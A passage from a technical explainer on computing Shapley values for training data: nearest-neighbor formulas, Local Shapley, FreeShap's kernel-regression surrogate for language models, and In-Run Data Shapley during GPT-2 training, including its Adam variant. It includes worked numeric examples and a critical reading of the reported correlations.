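Now compare two neighbors in the ranking, i and i + 1. No example lies between them, so if one replaces the other in a training set, it takes the same place in the ranking. The swap changes the score by (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/K if that place gets a vote, and by nothing otherwise. The difference between the two values is the average effect of this swap when the other n − 2 examples and one slot, which either i or i + 1 can fill, are in random order. The slot gets a vote if fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer examples come before it. Their number is equally likely to be 0, 1, and so on up to i − 1, so the probability is K/i, or 1 if i is no larger than K. This gives

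φ(i) = φ(i + 1) + [(cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁) / K] × min(K, i) / i

and one can work inward from the farthest example to the nearest.

Suppose there are three training examples, K = 1, and the labels in order of increasing distance are correct, wrong and correct. Then

φ(3) = 1/3

φ(2) = 1/3 + (0 − 1) × 1/2 = −1/6

φ(1) = −1/6 + (1 − 0) × 1 = 5/6

The values add up to 1, the score of the full set. The wrong example lowers the score in only one of the six orders, the one where the farthest example comes first and the nearest last. The farthest example gets its value of 1/3 from the two orders that start with it, although removing it from the full set would not change the score.

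Because Shapley values are linear, a training example's value for a whole validation set is the average of its values for each validation example. With 10,000 training and 1,000 validation examples, this means computing ten million distances and sorting 1,000 lists of 10,000 numbers. The method doesn't sample, so it has no sampling error. Jia and colleagues tested it on up to ten million examples and found it up to three orders of magnitude faster than permutation sampling for the same classifier.

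They also show that for an error of at most ε, only the nearest K or 1/ε examples, whichever is more, need to be valued, and the rest can be given a value of zero. For ε = 0.01 and K = 5, that means the nearest 100. A fast approximate search can find these without sorting everything, which made the calculation another 4.6 times faster on ten million photographs. However, the search was slower than the exact method when ε was small. An error of 0.01 is also large for big datasets, since the average value in a set of 10,000 examples is at most 0.0001.

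Later variants change the classifier or the score. The original score divides by K even when a subset has fewer than K members, so with K = 5 a single correctly labeled example scores only 0.2. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) proposes a "soft-label" score that better reflects how well the classifier performs. It takes the same time to compute and was better at finding mislabeled data on most of the datasets tested. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) lets all examples within a fixed distance vote, which removes the need for sorting. It also addresses the privacy risk that an example's value, which depends on everyone else's data, can leak information about that data.

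Shapley values are harder to compute when closer neighbors get more weight. The exact method of Jia and colleagues then needs on the order of nᴷ operations, or 10¹⁵ for n = 1,000 examples and K = 5. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) reduces this to a number that grows with n².

To use these formulas for a neural network, one can measure distances between the network's internal representations of the examples instead of between the raw inputs. The resulting classifier is still a different model from the fine-tuned network.

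### Training each influential subset once

Most models need training, but a single prediction may depend on only a few training examples. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each validation example a support set, the training examples that can noticeably affect its prediction. For a nearest-neighbor classifier, these are the nearest neighbors. For a decision tree, they are the training examples that end up in the same small branch. For a graph neural network, which learns from linked data such as papers that cite each other, they are the nodes within two links of the validation node.

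All other training examples count as null players for that prediction. A support set of ten examples has 1,024 subsets, however large the full training set is, and each subset needs only one training run because its score can be used in computing many values. In the email game, the score of 0.9 for emails A and C adds 0.15 to the value of each of them and subtracts 0.3 from B's. The support sets of similar validation examples also overlap, so one model can be used for several of them. To avoid training on the same subset twice, the algorithm goes through the validation examples in a fixed order and trains on each subset only at the first example whose support set contains it. Yang and colleagues prove that no correct algorithm for these local values can train fewer models. For larger support sets, they sample subsets and reuse the trained models in the same way.

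With a weighted nearest-neighbor classifier on handwritten digits, the local method took 0.9 million evaluations, compared with 1,126 million for sampling from the full training set, and was about 2,400 times faster. With a graph neural network, it reduced the number of training runs from 28.2 million to 1.7 million and was 28 times faster.

The local values agreed only partly with the values from the full training set. The Pearson correlation was 0.84 for the nearest-neighbor classifier and 0.52 for the graph network. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the full-set values, since both calculations stopped when the average value changed by less than 5%, which can end sampling too early. Larger support sets raised the nearest-neighbor classifier's correlation from 0.44 with one neighbor to 0.90 with 20.

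The support set also has to match the model. When Yang and colleagues gave the graph network nearest-neighbor support sets, the correlation was 0.11, no better than the 0.16 from random ones. For deep networks, they suggest choosing nearest neighbors by the network's internal representations, but they caution that a densely connected model may depend on all of its data. The number of training runs would also remain a problem, because 1.7 million one-minute fine-tuning runs take more than three GPU-years.

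### Kernel regression instead of fine-tuning

*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents FreeShap, short for "fine-tuning-free Shapley value", a method designed for language models that classify text. It replaces every fine-tuning run with a system of linear equations.

The method assumes that fine-tuning moves the parameters of a large pretrained network only slightly. For small moves, the network's output is close to a linear function of its parameters. Let ψ(x) be the gradient of the output for input x, which lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. A gradient step on another example x′ then changes the output for x in proportion to

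k(x, x′) = ψ(x) · ψ(x′)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This function is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. "Empirical" means that it comes from an actual network, while the original theory was about infinitely wide ones.

If the kernel stays fixed during training and the loss is the squared error, the outcome of training on S has a formula:

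f_S(x) = K(x, S) K(S, S)⁻¹ Y_S

Here K(S, S) is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of examples in S, and K(x, S) is the row of kernel values between x and each example in S. Y_S has one row per example, with a 1 in the column for that example's label and 0 elsewhere. This method, called kernel regression, produces one number per label and predicts the label with the largest number.

For example, suppose S contains a positive film review a and a negative review b, with k(a, a) = k(b, b) = 1 and k(a, b) = 0.2. A validation review x has k(x, a) = 0.6 and k(x, b) = 0.3. The formula gives 0.56 for "positive" and 0.19 for "negative", so the prediction is positive. Without a, the numbers are 0 and 0.3, so the prediction becomes negative.

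The algorithm first computes ψ for every training and validation example with the pretrained network. It then stores the kernel values for all pairs of training examples and all pairs of a validation and a training example. Finally, it samples permutations, but instead of training a model on each set S, it takes the rows and columns of the stored matrix that belong to S and applies the formula.

Only the first step uses the network. With 500 training and 872 validation examples, that step requires 1,372 gradients, while one ten-epoch fine-tuning run requires 5,000.

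The slowest remaining step is inverting K(S, S), which takes on the order of s³ operations for s examples. Since each set adds one example to the previous set, Wang and colleagues update the previous inverse, a method they call blockwise inversion. Let M be the old inverse, b the column of kernel values between the new example and the old ones, and d the new example's kernel value with itself. With u = Mb and r = d − b · u, the new inverse has M + uuᵀ/r in the block for the old examples, −u/r in the new row and column, and 1/r in the corner. Each update takes on the order of s² operations. For an ordering of 5,000 examples, this reduces the total number of operations by a factor of about 3,750, ignoring constants. Rounding errors could build up over so many updates, but the resulting values had a correlation of 0.998 with those from full inversion.

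Memory also limits the size of the training set. With n examples and C possible labels, the full kernel matrix is nC × nC, because the network has a separate output for each label. Wang and colleagues compute an n × n matrix for one output and use it for every label. In a test on film reviews, the single matrix matched retraining about as well as separate matrices did, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.69. At four bytes per number, the smaller matrix takes 100 megabytes for 5,000 examples, 18 gigabytes for 67,300 and 4 terabytes for a million.

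Shin, Rho and Kang (2026), in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, speed up the regressions by compressing the kernel matrix into a short list of q numbers per example. Each subset then needs only a q × q system of equations, however many examples it has. Their method was up to 22 times faster than FreeShap on BERT, a small language model from 2018, when they required accuracy after data selection to be within 0.01 of FreeShap's. With Llama 2, a larger model from 2023, the speedup was much smaller on some datasets, and in one case only 1.4 times. Part of the speedup came from truncation ending the passes earlier rather than from the smaller systems of equations. The method still starts from the full matrix, so it does not remove the memory limit.

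### How closely FreeShap matches retraining

To check FreeShap, Wang and colleagues compared it with permutation sampling that actually fine-tuned BERT. They froze the first eight of its twelve layers to save time, trained for ten epochs, and switched off two sources of randomness, dropout and the shuffling of the data. Each training set had 500 examples, but they compared the values of only 50 randomly chosen ones, using 200 orders. This takes at most 20,000 fine-tuning runs per training set, while valuing all 500 examples would take 100,000. They repeated the test three times on each of four tasks, then again with 1,000 training examples. The table gives the average Pearson correlations with the retraining-based values:

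| Task | FreeShap, 500 examples | Gradient Shapley, 500 | FreeShap, 1,000 | Gradient Shapley, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

FreeShap was closer to retraining than Gradient Shapley in every case. With 500 examples, its Spearman correlations were 0.53 to 0.73, lower than its Pearson correlations. If the values are roughly normally distributed, FreeShap and retraining put between two thirds and three quarters of pairs of examples in the same order. That is probably good enough to find a group of suspicious examples, but not to divide money among individual contributors.

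The true agreement could be higher, because the reference is noisy. If half of the variation in the reference values were sampling error, even perfect estimates would correlate with the reference at only about 0.71. Noise may also explain the lower correlations with 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues point out that the values are smaller in the larger set, while 200 orders leave about as much error. The small number of examples adds uncertainty too. A single correlation of 0.70 over 50 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.82, although averaging three trials narrows it.

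The speed advantage is clearer, although Wang and colleagues present running times only as graphs. On the film reviews, FreeShap was faster than both Gradient Shapley and retraining, but the retraining times for 500 and 5,000 examples and the Gradient Shapley time for 5,000 were projected. Once the matrix is built, the rest of the calculation can run on an ordinary processor, and the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the network. Building the matrix took longer for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 than for BERT, but on larger datasets the whole calculation was sometimes faster for Llama 2, because accuracy came within the truncation tolerance after fewer examples.

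Wang and colleagues also used FreeShap values to find flipped labels and to remove and select data, including with Llama 2. They compared the values directly with retraining only for BERT, so the evidence that the two match is weaker for larger models.

### Values from a classifier on the network's representations

A simpler surrogate is a small classifier trained on the network's internal representations of the examples. The network processes each example once, and only the small classifier has to be retrained for each subset. Ghorbani and Zou did this for flower photographs in 2019, but the small classifier was the model they were studying rather than a surrogate.

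*Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (Schoch, Mishra and Ji, 2023) uses the small classifier's values to choose data for fine-tuning the whole language model. Its method, TS-DShapley, calculates Shapley values within sampled subsets of the training set and combines them into values for all the examples, instead of valuing the whole set at once.

This second shortcut may change the weights on subset sizes. If the method samples random subsets of m examples each and takes a plain average, the result is a semivalue that puts a weight of 1/m on each size below m and none on larger sizes. An example's value then reflects what it adds to a small training set. As with Beta Shapley, that may help find bad examples, but the values leave out how much an example adds once most of the data is present.

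Schoch and colleagues report that the method selected better fine-tuning data for BERT-based models than existing selection methods did. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data could also outperform models fine-tuned on all of it. These results support using the values for selection, but they don't show that the values are close to the fine-tuned model's Shapley values, since a method can find useful training data without matching them.

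### How well surrogate values carry over

Ghorbani and Zou also measured how much values depend on the model. They valued the data of 22 British health centers for predicting ten kinds of cancer with three models. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings of the centers was 0.52 for logistic regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees), 0.42 for a random forest and nearest neighbors, and 0.32 for logistic regression and nearest neighbors. For one cancer, the correlation between the logistic regression and nearest neighbors rankings was −0.17. Some of this disagreement could be estimation error, but an example that helps a flexible model learn a curved relationship between inputs and labels can also make a linear model worse.

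A surrogate can match the real model's predictions on the full training set and still give different values. In the email game, lowering the score of email A alone from 0.7 to 0.6 leaves the full-data score at 0.9 but lowers A's value from 0.117 to 0.083. Shin and colleagues prove that, for kernel regression, close agreement on full-data predictions does not guarantee close agreement on values. They also found this in practice with two ways of compressing the kernel matrix, one that kept its strongest patterns (its leading eigenvectors) and one that rebuilt it from a random sample of its columns. The prediction errors were similar, but the first method's Shapley values were closer to FreeShap's.

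One argument for FreeShap is that the accuracy of kernel regression follows the accuracy of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two when they trained models on 1 to 1,000 examples. However, accuracy usually rises with more data for any reasonable model, so the two would correlate strongly even if the models disagreed about which examples helped. Comparing the examples' values directly gives better evidence, and those correlations were 0.55 to 0.84.

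Kernel regression can depart from fine-tuning for several reasons:

- **The kernel stays fixed.** FreeShap computes it once from the pretrained network, but fine-tuning can change which inputs the network represents as similar. The approximation should get worse with larger step sizes, longer training or tasks far from the pretraining data. Shin and colleagues leave kernels that change during fine-tuning to future work.
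- **Training never stops early.** The formula gives the result of training until the model fits every training label exactly, including wrong ones. A developer usually stops after a few epochs, so mislabeled examples may do more harm in the surrogate than in the real model. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of K(S, S), as Shin and colleagues do, reduces this exact fitting.
- **The training procedure differs.** Developers usually fine-tune classifiers with a different loss and with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Theory suggests a different kernel for the early stage of training with Adam, but Wang and colleagues found that the standard kernel agreed better with retraining overall.

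A biased surrogate can still be better than a noisy estimate from retraining. In the earlier example with 500 training examples, 174 GPU-days of retraining left a standard error more than twice the average value. Kernel regression has no seed noise, and running thousands more orders takes little compute, so its remaining error comes mostly from the difference between it and the original model. More compute does not reduce this difference.

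### Text generation

Wang and colleagues tested FreeShap on classification, where the model chooses one of a few labels. Even when BERT filled in a missing word, it chose only between options such as "great" and "terrible". A model that writes an answer chooses a long series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and each choice depends on the ones before it.

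A direct extension would need a kernel row for every token instead of every example. For 500 training answers of 200 tokens each, the matrix would grow from 1 megabyte to 40 gigabytes, even with a single kernel for the whole vocabulary. Sharing one kernel would be much harder to justify for a whole vocabulary than for two or three labels. Accuracy would no longer be an obvious utility function, since many answers can be good. Wang and colleagues call the extension non-trivial and leave it to future work. Their method also needs access to the network's parameters, so it can't be used on models that a company offers only as an online service.

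## Computing values during a single training run

Nearest-neighbor and kernel methods avoid retraining by valuing the data for a simpler model. Another method trains the real model once, as its developer would anyway, and records how each example changes the validation loss at every step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) call this In-Run Data Shapley in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. It needs one training run instead of thousands, and it also works for models that write text because it uses the loss rather than accuracy, but it changes what the values measure.

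### Splitting the run into steps

Suppose a training step had used only a subset S of its batch. The utility of S at that step is the change in validation loss that would have followed:

u(S) = L(θ − α Σ gᵢ) − L(θ)

As before, θ stands for the parameters and α for the step size. L is the validation loss, gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on example i, and the sum runs over the examples in S. (Programs usually average the gradients instead of adding them, which amounts to dividing α by the batch size.) Since u is a change in loss, a negative value means that the subset helped.

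At each training step, the examples in the batch are the players of a cooperative game, so each has a Shapley value for that step. All other training examples are null players and get zero. Wang and colleagues define the utility of a subset over the whole run as the sum of its utilities at the individual steps. An example's value for the run is therefore the sum of its values at the steps where it appeared, because the Shapley value is linear. The values of all the examples add up to the total change in validation loss during the run, by the efficiency property.

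An exact calculation for a batch of 16 would still take 65,536 validation scores at every step. But one step barely moves the parameters, so a Taylor expansion approximates the loss change well. The first-order version treats the loss as a straight slope. If g is the gradient of the validation loss, then

u(S) ≈ −α Σ g · gᵢ

Each example adds the same amount to every subset, so that amount is its value:

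φ(i) = −α g · gᵢ

An example helps if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the validation gradient, because a step that lowers the loss on the example then also lowers the validation loss. Under this first-order approximation, the Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values are the same, so the debate over which rule is fairest doesn't affect the values.

The first-order score is older than In-Run Data Shapley. Garima Pruthi and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the ideal form of TracIn, a method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training data. The ideal form took too much computation, so their practical version used only a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and only the last layer's parameters. Wang and colleagues showed that the ideal score is a Shapley value and found a fast way to compute it in full.

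The second-order version also accounts for the curvature of the loss. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. It adds ½α²(Σgᵢ)ᵀH(Σgᵢ) to u(S), so when example i joins S, the utility changes by an extra

α² [½ gᵢᵀHgᵢ + gᵢᵀH Σ gⱼ]

where the sum runs over the examples j already in S. In a random order, each other member of the batch comes before i half of the time, so on average this sum is half of the total over all the others. If G is the sum of all the gradients in the batch, including gᵢ, the value is

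φ(i) = −α g · gᵢ + (α²/2) gᵢᵀHG

The Banzhaf value gives the same formula because it also includes each of the other examples half of the time, but leave-one-out gives a different one because it always includes all of them.

### One step worked out by hand

Suppose that the step size is 0.1, the validation gradient is (1, 0) and the Hessian is the identity matrix, which means that the loss curves equally in both directions. The batch has two examples, X with gradient (2, 1) and Y with gradient (−1, 3), so G is (1, 4). The values are

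φ(X) = −0.1 × 2 + 0.005 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 4) = −0.2 + 0.03 = −0.17

φ(Y) = −0.1 × (−1) + 0.005 × (−1 × 1 + 3 × 4) = 0.1 + 0.055 = 0.155

X helped and Y did harm. Their values add up to −0.015, the change in validation loss when the step uses both examples.

The definition gives the same answer. A step on X alone changes the loss by −0.175, and a step on Y alone changes it by 0.15. If X comes first, it gets −0.175 and Y gets 0.16. If Y comes first, it gets 0.15 and X gets −0.165. The averages are −0.17 for X and 0.155 for Y, which match the formula exactly because the loss in this example, unlike the loss of a real network, has no higher-order terms.

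The first-order values are −0.2 and 0.1, which add up to −0.1, almost seven times the real change. The step moves the second parameter by 0.4, but the first-order formula leaves out the effect of this movement because the validation gradient is zero in that direction. Real training steps are usually much smaller. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Wang and colleagues compared the approximations with the actual loss changes for random subsets of a batch. After excluding the most extreme 20% of cases, they found a typical error below 10% for the first-order version and below 4% for the second-order one.

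In the conference version, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025) also checked the values themselves. They estimated the values for one batch of 16 by sampling 1,000 random orders, and the first-order formula had a root-mean-square error of about 0.0003 against these estimates. This error is hard to interpret without the typical size of a value. The check also covers only one step, so it shows that the formula describes that step well, but not that the values summed over a run match the results of retraining.

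### Getting every dot product from one backward pass

A backward pass computes gradients by working from the loss back through the layers. Ordinary training runs one backward pass for the whole batch, which yields only the sum of the gradients. Getting each gᵢ separately would take one pass per example and would be at least 16 times as slow for a batch of 16. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a technique they call the ghost dot-product, which computes the dot products without forming the individual gradients.

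It relies on the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights to get an output. The backward pass computes b, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the weight in row j and column k is then aⱼ × bₖ. Since every entry is a product of this kind, the dot product of two gradients splits into two smaller ones:

gᵢ · g = (aᵢ · a) × (bᵢ · b)

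where the letters without subscripts belong to the validation example. Suppose a training example has input (1, 2) and output gradient (1, −1), while the validation example has (3, 1) and (2, 0). The full weight gradients are matrices with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) for the training example and rows (6, 0) and (2, 0) for the validation example. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives 10. The shortcut gives 5 × 2 = 10. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, it replaces two matrices of 589,824 numbers with four lists of 768.

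At each training step, the procedure is:

1. Add the validation example to the batch and run one backward pass on the sum of all the losses. An example's output affects only its own loss, so this pass produces a separate b for every example.
2. In each layer, multiply the two small dot products for every training example. Add the results over the layers to get g · gᵢ.
3. Rebuild the gradient of the training examples alone from the stored a and b, and use it to update the parameters. This takes no second backward pass.

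In a language model, every token of a text has its own a and b, so the dot product becomes a sum over pairs of tokens. With long texts and narrow layers, comparing all the pairs can take more memory than forming the gradient matrices. In that case, the program can form the matrices from a and b, still with one backward pass. The second-order version also needs HG, which is the same for every example in the batch, so one extra backward pass is enough.

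Wang and colleagues measured the speed of training GPT-2 on one graphics processor:

| Training method | Texts per second |
|---|---|
| No valuation | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost technique | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost technique | 34.4 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

First-order valuation slows training by about 7%, and second-order valuation slows it by a little more than half. The paper describes the ghost technique as more than 30 times faster than computing separate gradients, but these figures imply 17 times for first-order and 19 times for second-order valuation. Either way, it is much faster than retraining. A full GPT-2 run took about four days, so computing first-order values would add roughly eight hours.

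### Valuing the training data of GPT-2

Wang and colleagues applied the method to pretraining, where values that require retraining are infeasible to compute. They trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, without its copyrighted parts. They reversed the sign when reporting these results, so a positive value means that a text helped.

After 20,000 training steps, about 16% of the texts had negative second-order values, although the creators of the Pile had already filtered it. Some were blank space, meaningless numbers or symbols left over from web crawling. Others looked normal, and the researchers attribute their negative values to a mismatch with the validation set. They then removed every text with a negative value and trained a new model, which reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. Using influence functions, which estimate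 leave-one-out values from the final model, to choose which texts to remove also sped up training, though slightly less.

This is good evidence that the sign of the value is informative, since the test uses a model trained from the start on the remaining data. But the test covers only the beginning of training, because the new model trained for 10,000 steps, a fiftieth of the 500,000 in the researchers' longest run. Removing the data also saved only a quarter of those 10,000 steps, or 2,500, while the run that produced the values took 20,000. Cleaning data in this way saves computation only if several later models use the cleaned data, or if the benefit lasts through a much longer run.

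The researchers also tested whether a text contributes to outputs that don't copy it. They took a training text, asked GPT-4 to write four increasingly distant versions, and used each version as the validation example. The table shows where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts, averaged over three originals:

| Validation text | In-Run, first-order | In-Run, second-order | Influence function | Word matching |
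|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 32 | 39 | 2 |
| Different text on a similar topic | 146 | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

Word matching works well but fails when the words change completely. In one case, a Wikipedia article about a Malaysian band ranked high for a short story about a violinist who discovers jazz. Wang and colleagues conclude that copyright owners deserve payment even when a model's output does not resemble their work. The ranks support a weaker claim. A text ranked 146th out of 320,000 is clearly among the more relevant ones, but payment depends on the size of its value, and most values in the study were close to zero. The conclusion also rests on three original texts, which is few for a claim about copyright.

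In another test, the researchers counted how many of the 1,000 highest-valued texts came from the same source as the validation text. In-Run values did better than word matching for computer code but worse for legal documents, where word matching scored 73 and the second-order values scored 17. If the aim is only to find related texts, a simple search engine may do as well or better.

### A different question from retraining

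Retraining-based Data Shapley scores a model trained only on S, but In-Run Data Shapley never trains such a model. At each step, it starts from the parameters produced by the full training set, works out what S would have done in that one step, and then returns to the actual run for the next step. The sum of these one-step effects is therefore not the performance of any model that someone could train.

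A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 1, and the training loss and validation loss are both half the square of that parameter. The training set is two copies of one example, and training takes one gradient step on each copy with a step size of 0.5. Each step halves the parameter, so it goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the validation loss goes from 0.5 to 0.125 to 0.031.

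| Measure of the loss reduction | Copy used at step 1 | Copy used at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In-Run value | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Retraining-based Data Shapley value | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Rise in the final loss if the step is skipped | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Retraining gives the two identical copies equal values, while In-Run Data Shapley gives 80% of the credit to the copy that happened to come first. This doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, because the copies make different contributions in the In-Run game, where the first improves an untrained model and the second improves one that is already better. But a data supplier might reasonably object to receiving a quarter as much for the same data because of a random shuffle.

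Wang and colleagues explain that the second-order version lowers the value of an example when the training set contains many copies of it, because the interaction term spreads the credit among them. The term does this only for copies in the same batch. With 320,000 texts and batches of 16, two given texts share a batch only about once in 20,000 shuffles. Copies in different batches affect each other only through the model, which learns less from a text after training on a copy of it.

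Valuing data for a single run also has advantages. Shapley's axioms do not apply directly when the order of the data matters, so retraining-based methods usually average over all possible runs. In-Run Data Shapley keeps the actual sequence of batches and applies the axioms only inside each batch, where there is no order. It also avoids the arbitrary choice of whether to retrain on, say, a tenth of the data with the step size and batch size that suit the full dataset.

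The values also contain no seed noise, because the seeds are part of the run. But a run with other seeds would pass through different parameters and generally give different values. This matters for data selection, which uses the values from one run to choose the data for another, but not for explaining why a particular deployed model behaves as it does.

Wang and colleagues recommend retraining-based values when the goal is to learn how data contributes to a learning method in general. These values also work for models that do not learn in steps, such as nearest-neighbor classifiers. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that single-run methods also treat future training data as fixed, so they account for how removing an example changes the model's later parameters but not how it changes the data the model later receives. This assumption fails when a system's own behavior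 determines its later training data.

### Effects that fade or last

In-Run Data Shapley credits an example with its effect on the loss immediately after the step that uses it. Later steps can preserve or erase that effect. In the example with two copies, the method credits the step 1 copy with reducing the loss by 0.375, but skipping it would raise the final loss by only 0.094, because the other copy would make up most of the difference.

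Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, follow the effect to the end of training instead. They estimate how the final loss would change if one example were missing from one step and every later batch stayed the same. For an example used at step t, the estimate is

α g_final · (I − αH_last) … (I − αH_next) gᵢ

where g_final is the validation gradient at the end of training, I is the identity matrix, and each H is the Hessian of the training loss at one of the steps after t. Each factor in the product carries the example's effect through one later step, shrinking or redirecting it on the way. In-Run Data Shapley has no such product. In the example with two copies, the step at which the second copy arrives multiplies the first copy's effect by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the formula gives both copies the same score, 0.0625. This is below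 the true 0.094 because the steps are so large.

The two approaches value data differently. In the GPT-2 study, average In-Run values shrank toward zero over the first 10,000 steps, so examples used early got most of the credit. For a validation text about mathematics, general web pages had positive values in the first few steps, then quickly turned negative and ended near zero. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest that general text teaches the basics of language early on. Wang, Song and colleagues followed effects to the end of training in another small language model. Data used at the very start had a large influence on the final model, data used over a long stretch after that had little, and influence then grew toward the end. An early text about quantum computing, for example, loses influence if similar texts arrive later, since they teach the model the same things.

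The experiments do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and the later one adjusted for the step size. They measure two different things that can both be called "contribution". In-Run values show what reduced the loss at each moment of training, but an analyst who wants to know how an example affected the finished model needs its effect at the end.

In-Run Data Shapley also needs the validation data before training begins, because it compares gradients during the run. This is seldom a problem in fine-tuning, where the developer usually already has a validation set. It is a serious problem if copyright owners are to be paid according to what a model generates, because those outputs don't exist until after training. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the values from them later, but they acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints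 can greatly affect the result and that nobody knows which ones to save.

Wang, Song and colleagues solve this by storing a compressed vector, called a data value embedding, for each use of each training example. The vector's dot product with the gradient of any new test example gives the influence almost instantly. The drawback is the storage required, which was 171 gigabytes for a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1% of the Pile.

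### When the optimizer is Adam

The formulas so far assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers mostly train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW but computed values as if each step had been an SGD step. The values therefore describe steps that the training program never took, and they need not add up to the run's actual loss change.

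Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients, m, and one of its squared gradients, s. At each step it updates them with the new batch gradient and moves the parameter:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁) × gradient

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

θ ← θ − α m / (√s + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √s gives smaller steps to parameters whose gradients are usually large, which can change the ranking of the examples. Suppose X and Y again have gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 3), but the validation gradient is (1, 1) and √s is (4, 0.5). The plain dot products are 3 for X and 2 for Y, so X looks more helpful. After division by √s, they are 2.5 for X and 5.75 for Y, so Y looks more helpful.

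*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to Adam by treating the averages from the previous step as fixed and approximating Adam's division with a linear formula. Each example's score then depends on a dot product with its gradient again, so the ghost technique works as before. On GPT-2, it ran at 95% of normal training speed (87.9 texts per second against 92.4) and used almost no extra memory. Computing the gradients separately cut the speed to 25.6 texts per second and used two and a half times as much memory.

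Their main theorem needs correcting before anyone uses it. It gives the value of example z at one step as

φ(z) = −α g · m / (√s + ε)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on z, so, taken literally, the formula assigns every example in the batch the effect of the entire Adam step. The scores in a batch of 16 would then add up to 16 times the loss change the batch produced. The paper's appendix derives a better formula for the actual computation. It splits the score into a history term, which comes from the old average m and is the same for all examples, and a gradient term, which is proportional to the example's own gradient.

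The history term still should not be part of a Shapley value. Adam would move the parameters in the direction of m even if the batch were empty, so the effect of that movement is part of u(∅), and only the gradient term is a marginal contribution. Suppose the history term changes the loss by −0.05, and the gradient terms of X and Y change it by −0.03 and +0.01. The whole step then changes the loss by −0.07.

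| Formula | X | Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main theorem, taken literally | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| History term plus gradient term | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Gradient term only | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Including the history term makes Y seem to help, although Y raised the loss. The gradient terms alone leave −0.05 unassigned, which is correct because examples in earlier batches produced that part of the movement. The history term adds the same amount to every example in a step, so it doesn't change the ranking within that step, but it can change the ranking over a whole run because examples in different batches get different amounts.

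### How much the optimizer matters

Ding and colleagues report several correlations, and their abstract, introduction and figures give different ones for the SGD formula. They come from different comparisons:

| Pearson correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.058 | Retraining-based values under SGD and under Adam |
| 0.11 | In the abstract: the SGD formula and true contributions under Adam. Probably In-Run scores from separate SGD and Adam runs, the one comparison in the results that has no figure of its own |
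| 0.74 | In the introduction: the SGD formula and true contributions, with no experiment named. Possibly from tests at several step sizes |
| 0.84 | The SGD formula and the actual loss changes after single Adam steps, in one run |
| 0.999 | The Adam formula and the same one-step loss changes |
| 0.98 | The fast version of the Adam formula and the full version |
| 0.75 | The same comparison in the first ten steps only |

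The figure of 0.84 is the most informative one for the SGD formula, because the paper describes the experiment behind it and compares the formula with what Adam actually did. By that measure, the formula is a mediocre proxy. The abstract's 0.11 would make it nearly useless, but that figure compares two separate runs, which also pass through different parameters, so a low correlation need not mean that the formula is wrong.

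The figure of 0.058 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because noise alone could explain the disagreement between the SGD and Adam values. Ding and colleagues take the figure to show that the value of an example depends on the optimizer, which is plausible, but they estimated both sets of values with truncated Monte Carlo. The Spearman correlation between the two sets was 0.047, about the same as the 0.038 that Wang and Jia found when only the seed changed. Comparing two Adam calculations with different seeds would have shown how much of the disagreement the optimizer causes.

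The Adam formula predicts the immediate effect of one example on one step very accurately, with a correlation of 0.999. The correlation stayed above 0.96 for step sizes from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. Since the reference is also a single Adam step, this comparison does not test whether the sums over a run match retraining, or whether the shared history term belongs in the values. The lower figure for the first ten steps matters more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. With 500 examples, batches of 16 and three epochs, those steps are about a tenth of the run, and the loss often falls fastest during them.

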